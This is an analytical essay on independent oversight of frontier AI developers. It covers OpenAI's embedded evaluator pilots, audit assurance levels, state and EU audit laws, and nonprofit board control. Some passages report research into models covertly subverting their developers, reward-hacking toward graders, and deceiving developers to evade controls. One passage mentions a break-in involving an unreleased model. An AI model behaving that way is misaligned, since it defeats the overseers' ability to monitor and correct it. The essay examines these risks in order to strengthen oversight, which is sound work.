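Under the protocol on scoping and iteration, OpenAI matches access to the question being evaluated. According to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), evaluators may receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the staff responsible. The scope can change as the work goes on. Transluce, for instance, will report publicly what extra access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI still makes the decision, but public reporting gives it a reason not to refuse lightly.

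The evaluators work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. For Transluce, OpenAI supplies the devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace, and pays for the computing. This arrangement directly addresses the kind of failure METR had, because the records can stay on OpenAI's systems.

Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that is not enough, it can raise them with the committee directly. An evaluator can therefore appeal beyond management, but only within OpenAI and its parent charity.

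Under the protocol on employee discussions, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms the information in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a week. Apollo can report the outage if it finds the gap in the logs, but if the logs are outside its scope, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

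The rule has a fair reason, since one employee's remark may be mistaken or out of date. But it is most restrictive when an employee wants to report something management would rather not confirm.

OpenAI's fifth protocol covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is generally a wait between reviewing a company and taking a job where that review would create a conflict. OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of Transluce's embedded team in advance, and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security problems and confidentiality problems. Companies normally vet people who will handle trade secrets, but this vetting also gives OpenAI some say over who examines it.

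The last protocol concerns publication and responsible disclosure. In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling the owner of a system about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before telling the public. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

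OpenAI's redaction terms are not obviously harsher than Anthropic's. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", and METR described Anthropic's right to redact the October assessment in almost the same words. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator reads is non-public, so both companies could redact very broadly. The companies differ more in how much they let the evaluator see.

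### The four pilots

OpenAI chose three nonprofit or research-focused evaluators with a record of outside testing, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network).

| Evaluator | Question | Team and time | Material | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | In the first stage, selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, and monitoring systems | Two public reports, with possible redactions |
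| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did tests and monitors miss? | First of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, training and evaluation attempts, and misalignment monitoring records from that run | Independent, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents, and a handful of models with their raw chains of thought | A public report with results from released models only |
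| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in a training run? | Interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's pilot is the most ambitious. The subversion that Apollo Research is looking for includes attempts by a model to undermine the alignment of its successors as well as its own. Apollo will assess four claims:

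1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the rest. The first three claims are all negatives, so limited access could produce findings unwelcome to OpenAI much more easily than it could reassure the public. A single clear case of attempted subversion would refute the third claim, and Apollo might find one in a small sample of records, but no small sample could establish that there were no cases anywhere.

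OpenAI picked the training run, but within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns. The two have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring again. This arrangement is probably the best of the four designs for finding a problem that OpenAI has missed, if the problem is in the chosen run.

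Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to oversight. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot and has editorial control of its report, but its agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. If such a model deceived its users in ways that OpenAI's tests missed, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it couldn't tell the public. Readers could still learn about a badly designed test if the flaw also showed up with a released model.

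The ban protects commercially valuable information about models that competitors have not seen. It also keeps the public from seeing the models that embedding was meant to reach, since one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased prototype. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It also intends to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final.

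### The dispute over Altman's pledge

On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The pilots do not provide it, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise.

Part of the criticism is about whom the evaluators can talk to. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to speak to employees at all. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a worry about a manager might well decide to keep quiet.

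Von Arx's other main objection was the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI could defend this on security grounds, because years of staff messages would contain product plans and research secrets that are irrelevant to the evaluators' questions and hard to separate out. But an employee might first mention an odd result in these messages, well before anyone writes it up. OpenAI could have allowed searches of a few relevant channels, which would have fitted its own model of scoped access.

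OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practice. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and OpenAI has a process for giving them statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

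This is a reasonable defence of the pilots as a first step, but it does not explain why Altman promised more. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. The Accord calls only for an independent outside assessment of a company's controls, so the pilots may well satisfy it. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thought it appeared to be retreating from the stronger September pledge. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

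In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. It later said that the terms of its pilot with OpenAI did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo went ahead anyway, and treats its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work as essential to the deal.

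Apollo used that right within three weeks. In early December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. OpenAI's November announcement had described access to several models and checkpoints for the first stage alone. Either the two sides understood the agreement differently or one of them has described it badly.

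If Meinke is right, the restriction matters a good deal even for the first claim, about training incentives. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. One part of a training run could therefore look harmless while a later part did not. Researchers at Nightingale told EconoTimes that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Apollo has said each of its reports will list the questions it could not assess.

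## The case for audits and supervisors backed by law

When Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how much of a model's training their pilot covered, Apollo could complain in public, but no law entitled it to see more. Critics of voluntary oversight think METR's much more generous deal with Anthropic has the same weakness, because a company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily.

### Access that depends on goodwill

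In September 2026, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too close to the company, was too small, and had no authority of its own. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could remove METR's staff if they caused trouble, and the staff would know it. Gyges ranks this lack of authority last among the objections and treats METR's ties to Anthropic as far more serious. But the lack of authority is the problem that most needs a law. METR could hire more people, and Anthropic could invite an evaluator with fewer ties, but any replacement would still be there by invitation.

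A company's power to expel an evaluator can lead the evaluator to soften its findings even if the company never uses that power, because the evaluator's next round of access depends on the company it criticises. The company also has the most reason to expel the evaluator when a finding threatens an important release, which is when the public most needs the evaluator to have access.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal for oversight that doesn't rely on companies' goodwill, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They found that evaluators depend on companies for access and sometimes for funding, and that companies can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews. They also worry that careful developers will volunteer to take on the burden of outside review, while less careful ones can skip it and make similar claims about safety. Customers could pressure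 developers that refuse, but some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., put little priority on having customers.

Revocable access is still some check. Under the terms Anthropic announced a month after Gyges wrote, METR can publish without the company's approval. It could presumably tell the public if Anthropic revoked its access, which would embarrass Anthropic after it had promised to let evaluators in. But Anthropic could decide to accept the embarrassment, and METR would no longer see what happened inside the company.

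Gyges also points out that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. That contract could make the auditor expensive to remove, but it would not bind Anthropic's competitors, and the two parties could always agree to change it.

### What a bank examiner can do

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators he proposed to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank examiners may do similar daily work, but their authority comes from statute. The National Bank Act lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose a friendlier examiner or end the examination. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

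Examiners also rate the bank from 1 (strongest) to 5, based on factors such as its capital, loan quality, and management. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and make it harder for the bank to get a merger approved.

If the bank is doing something unsafe, the examiner's agency can order it to stop and fix the problem. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act also lets the agency fine the bank and remove its officers. A bank can usually contest an order at a hearing first, but in urgent cases the agency can issue a temporary order immediately. Bank regulators have to refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, so Gyges overstates their role in writing that they "will send bank employees to prison".

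METR's six embedded staff can see a great deal inside Anthropic, but only because Anthropic lets them. They cannot question anyone under oath or order changes, and their judgement of the company's risk has no automatic consequences. OpenAI's assessors also lack these powers, and they see less.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its conclusions. Bank examination reports and ratings are confidential, so depositors never learn what the examiner thought of their bank. Bank supervisors therefore rely on their legal powers, while embedded evaluators rely on publicity. Legal powers can fail too, as they did when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 under supervisors who had all of these powers.

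### What would count as an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose oversight closer to financial auditing than to bank supervision. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, a third party rigorously verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks must be based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not every author endorses every claim.

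On this view, the auditor has to examine the whole company. An audit can be accurate about what it covered and still misrepresent the company's overall risk, which the paper calls an abstraction error. Auditors might find that a flagship product is well controlled but miss an internal research model with much broader permissions. The company might loosen a safety filter the week after the audit, leaving the auditors' conclusion out of date. It could also guard its public service well but leave the computers that store its models exposed. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI risks the first of these errors if its scope is as narrow as Apollo says.

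To avoid such errors, auditors would look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing power are useful because a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in them.

The paper also recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, meaning that they count the refusal against the company. Similarly, when financial auditors can't get the evidence they need, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Drawing an adverse inference goes further than the public statements that METR, Apollo and Transluce can make about their working conditions, which leave readers to decide how suspicious to be. Evaluators could adopt this stricter practice without waiting for a law.

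Under the proposal, private firms and nonprofits would do the audits. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors, and punish negligent ones. The authors doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists to do the audits themselves, and they would rather not concentrate power over AI oversight in a single institution. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron to inspect the firms that audit public companies. An equivalent for AI could pay its staff more than the government does and take away an auditor's accreditation.

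METR's account of its role fits this division of labour. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR said its top priority was the science of evaluation and that it aimed to build methods anyone could use, including governments and other auditors.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give very rough cost estimates for each.

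| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Prompts to several versions of a model, chains of thought, some internal information about one system, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
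| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; around $1 million or more | Adds a partial view of model internals, samples of training logs, unredacted safety cases, records of computing use and past incidents, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; whether staff followed the release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Adds a full view of all models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major training runs the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
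| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Adds tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, physical tests of hardware, and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The big change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it and that the areas it sampled are typical. From AAL-3 upward, the auditor tries to rule out deception. Even then, someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is intended for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

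They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the best existing reviews, including METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, reached only AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 with enough investment. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were uncertain about both.

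METR's access at Anthropic now appears to go well beyond AAL-1. OpenAI's assessors will see some of the records that AAL-2 calls for, such as training records and safety cases, though each assessor will examine only a narrow question. Access has become much deeper in less than a year without any American law requiring it, which is probably the best evidence against the view that these companies will give outsiders access only if compelled. But AAL-3 requires the auditor to have authority to examine anything it chooses, and neither company has agreed to that.

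### Who may look, by law

Four laws now bear directly on outside access to the most advanced models, one European and three from American states.

| Law | Who may look | At what | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office, or independent experts the Commission appoints | Documents, other information needed to judge compliance, and the model itself, including source code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
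| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | State officials, who receive reports from the company | Risk assessments, and serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State officials, who receive reports from the company | Risk assessments, and serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
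| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027, with audits from 2028) | An independent auditor that the company hires; state officials receive reports | For the auditor, all materials reasonably necessary to check compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or to investigate a serious risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing these rules.

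An expert appointed by the Commission does not owe the job to the company under review, which answers the main complaint about voluntary access. But Article 92 allows evaluations in particular circumstances, not a permanent presence. The Act's duties also apply to models on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover a prototype that never leaves the company, like one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

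The EU's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. For the riskiest models, signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no one qualified. They must give those evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that prompts and answers might be enough for a minor update, while a big jump in capability would call for some view of the model's internals. Full access might suit cases where the release decision depends on the results. This would be a sensible rule, but the code does not require it.

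Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three American laws as sharing a "core regulatory template". Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents. Officials in California and New York mostly learn what the company tells them, and neither state's law requires a company to admit an outside reviewer.

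New York is still building the staff to read these reports. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Companies have until January 1, 2027, to register through a portal that opened in November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). Also in November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would let a state with few specialists draw on reports made elsewhere.

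### The first audit mandate

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. The audit requirement starts in 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who understand frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, though the company may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, along with any other materials it reasonably needs. The company can require the auditor to read these materials on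 company premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The lead auditor must sign the report.

This gives the auditor a legal claim to information. METR has no such claim, but it has more freedom to speak. In Illinois the company receives the audit report, decides what to redact, and publishes the redacted version with a summary within 30 days. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The audit provisions do not give the auditor a right to publish anything itself.

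State officials may not see much more than the public. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to hold some, but a company could still argue that it doesn't have to hand one over. Bank supervisors, by contrast, write the examination reports themselves, so a bank cannot withhold them.

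Under the Illinois law, the company also chooses its auditor. It can't avoid being audited, but the audit provisions don't stop it from hiring a different auditor the following year, so it keeps much of its power over the individual reviewer. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that companies can be penalized for failing to have the audit done or failing to report an incident. A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and is about what Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit would cost. A company that cared only about money might therefore see little difference between paying for the audit and paying the penalty. The European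 maximum of 3% of turnover would be a much stronger deterrent.

The duty to report incidents also has gaps. Most of the Act's categories require death, injury or enormous damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in began in a cybersecurity test and caused no known injuries, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it under the Act.

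Other lawmakers are considering audits. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit frontier developers. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and the White House Accord calls for outside assessment but does not legally require it. If Congress passed an equivalent audit law, Illinois could let companies comply with it instead.

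### Too few auditors and no settled standards

Many of the people who know most about frontier AI have worked for the companies that build it, and many still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under review, but would let other experts do limited technical work if they disclosed their holdings. They also suggest training academics. Auditors may also be reluctant to take the work, since a small firm could be sued for far more than its fee if a company disputed its findings or a model it had approved caused harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend some legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

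The shortage of auditors is a serious objection to requiring AAL-3 audits everywhere immediately, but a weaker one to the Illinois law, which covers only a handful of companies and gives them until 2028. An audit costing $1 million would not strain a company with $500 million in revenue, and guaranteed yearly demand would give audit firms a reason to train people.

The lack of standards is harder to answer. No generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI are detailed enough, and standards that take years to revise could fall behind models that change in months. Cotra's doubts about verification apply here too, because an auditor cannot confirm a vague claim. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy and set few standards for what it must achieve. Under the Illinois audit, a company could publish an undemanding framework,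 follow it faithfully, and receive a clean report. Detailed promises would give the auditor more to find fault with, so the audit might encourage companies to promise less.

Box-ticking is therefore a real danger, and the record of financial auditing is not reassuring. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both had outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients, and say that even after reforms, auditors can follow procedures and miss larger problems. They propose writing durable goals into the rules, keeping the methods flexible, and having an oversight body redo some audits to see whether it reaches the same conclusions. Without such a body, the public could trust a mandatory audit more than it deserved.

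Some people conclude that voluntary pilots must come first, which is close to OpenAI's defence of its narrow assessments. Pilots have already solved some practical problems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that AVERI, Brundage's institute, reported in August. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment that kept Google's model weights and AVERI's questions confidential. Such methods could make companies less afraid of deep access, though Flash-Lite is a small model and the test covered only its answers to safety prompts.

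Pilots may be necessary, but companies decide which ones happen. They have little reason to volunteer to try unannounced inspections or an auditor who chooses what to examine, so those methods could stay untested as long as testing is voluntary. A law with a long lead time can change this. Levi and colleagues already suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois requires one.

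## The case for control by a nonprofit parent

The main attraction of a nonprofit parent is the power to hold back a model, which a committee of the parent charity's board already has at OpenAI. Auditors in Illinois will not have that power even if they find something alarming, and their audits do not start until 2028. The charity's directors have a legal duty to its mission. They also rank above the company's management, so they shouldn't have to negotiate to see its plans.

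A charity that holds shares that give it control of an AI company can act on its concerns without an invitation or a new law. METR can only report its concerns about Anthropic, though it probably sees far more of the company's daily work than a charity's directors would.

A charity's board can also replace the people in charge. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded, nonprofit law expert David Schizer testified that a charity's board has a particularly important responsibility to choose and evaluate the chief executive. He also said the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

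### How a charity came to control OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and capped their returns. Altman testified at the Musk trial that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

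By 2024, OpenAI wanted to change its structure again, and its first plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review that October, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and OpenAI's charity is meant to benefit everyone. After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it agreed that the charity would stay in control.

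OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the charity became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, and their returns are no longer capped.

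Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates who had followed the restructuring closely, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original plan. Without the attorneys general's involvement, the charity might have ended up with a large endowment and no say over the company's models.

The charity's stake also gives it a reason to want the company to grow. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that the stake was worth close to $200 billion, which the charity can eventually spend on medical research and other good causes. A director who cares about those causes might hesitate to delay a profitable model, even if they would not personally profit from it.

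### The chain of control today

The charity controls OpenAI Group PBC through a special class of shares, called Class N, regardless of how much of the company it owns. These shares give the charity's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, who oversee Altman and the rest of management. Investors own roughly three quarters of the company but cannot appoint any directors.

The charity's board can also remove the company's directors. However, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint directors, so it leaves open whether anyone else can remove them.

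The charity's Safety and Security Committee also supervises the company's safety work directly, without going through the company's board. This could matter if the company's directors were reluctant to act, although most of the charity's directors also sit on that board.

The company needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets, or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. These protections will matter more if OpenAI lists on the stock market, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the charity's and the committee's powers will remain in force after the listing.

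The charity could still give up control, because the memorandum allows its board to relinquish the Class N shares. That would presumably count as a change of control, and the charity must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to one.

### What the restructuring agreements require

Delaware set out its terms in a Statement of No Objection, which matches the California memorandum on most main points. Both states required OpenAI to change the duty of the company's directors on safety questions.

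Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance its mission against other interests, but on safety and security issues OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. They must disregard shareholders' interests, which would seem to include the charity's own stake. The rule is both a promise to two states and part of the company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain considers it the most important concession the attorneys general won.

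Suppose a new model is ready, a competitor is about to release something similar, and the safety team wants another month of tests. Directors of an ordinary company could lawfully decide that the delay would cost too much. OpenAI's directors have to ignore the lost revenue and decide based on whether the delay would serve the mission.

The rule does not guarantee caution, though. A director could sincerely believe that humanity would benefit from having the model sooner, or that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, objects that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. Delaware's description of the mission includes safe development, but the duty still leaves much to directors' judgement.

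The rule's scope is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. The rule would surely cover a decision to release a model with dangerous hacking skills, but it is less clear whether it covers a decision to train faster or to sign a military contract.

The company must also follow the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Directors who had to protect shareholders would find this very hard to justify, but control by a charity makes it at least conceivable. OpenAI has given little public indication of how it regards the promise now.

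### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

The committee got its main powers before the restructuring. In September 2024, OpenAI turned it from an advisory group into one that could supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, and Altman left it, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The 2025 agreements made it harder for OpenAI to take these powers back. OpenAI must now give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to them.

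The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it can therefore require more than what is in the company's policy. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

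The agreements mention halting a release, but not halting a training run or stopping the company from using a model internally. The committee might be able to do both, because the memorandum promises it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the company and the charity. OpenAI has not published the contract, so the public cannot tell how far the right extends. The gap could matter for unreleased models like the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

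Kolter must sit on the charity's board but not on the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive everything its directors regularly get, plus any other safety information they're given. In one respect this is better access than any embedded evaluator has, because he can watch the company's most senior people decide what to do about a risk. But he mostly learns what management tells the board. If managers don't know about a problem, or leave it out of the board papers, he may not hear of it.

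The right to resources could help with this. The company must give the charity, free of charge, whatever staff, research, and models the charity reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides. METR and Transluce have no comparable right. The committee could presumably use it to have OpenAI's researchers run a test, which would go well beyond reading board papers. The agreement that sets out the details is also unpublished, and there is no public sign that the committee has its own staff to make such requests.

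The committee and the evaluators could therefore be more useful together than alone. Directors with other jobs are unlikely to read thousands of transcripts, but they can act on the unredacted findings that Transluce will send them.

The public gets much less information. The company must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission, but it had not published one by September 2026, shortly before the first was due. The company writes the report, not the charity. The agreements do not require the report to describe the committee's decisions, so OpenAI could comply by reporting on its products and donations. Not For Private Gain has asked for details of when the committee used its powers, what resources it had, and how it learned of safety incidents.

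The attorneys general can ask for more. Senior people at the company must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the charity's board must be available to do so twice a year.

### Two formal requests for delay

Shortly after the restructuring, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever blocked or delayed a model, according to UNB. At about the same time, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

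Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had many other times asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He added that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

These delays are the best public evidence that the committee has real power. A delay can hurt a company in a close race, and none of OpenAI's outside evaluators could have ordered one. The informal delays may matter even more than the formal ones, because if staff know that the committee will hold up a launch until it gets an answer, they have a good reason to find the answer in advance.

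But the testimony gives little basis for judging how well the committee uses its power. Kolter's quoted remarks do not name the models or explain what worried the committee. His account would fit either a two-day delay over a missing test result or a two-month delay over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very burdensome. Either request could date from before the restructuring, since the committee had been able to delay launches since 2024.

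The committee has gained expertise since then. In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the committee and the charity's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He also advises the US government on AI safety, and in that role he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. He takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously and knows how labs train models, so he should be harder to reassure with a vague briefing than a director from banking or retail.

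### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Google, Meta and Anthropic have no nonprofit parent, and their shareholders would have to give up a lot of power to create one. Anthropic instead gave a trust some power over its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes the design. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that originally let it elect a growing number of directors.

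The trust can now choose a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out the trust's and the founders' powers.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it chooses | All | A majority |
| Power over a model's release | Its committee can halt one | Acts through the directors it chooses |
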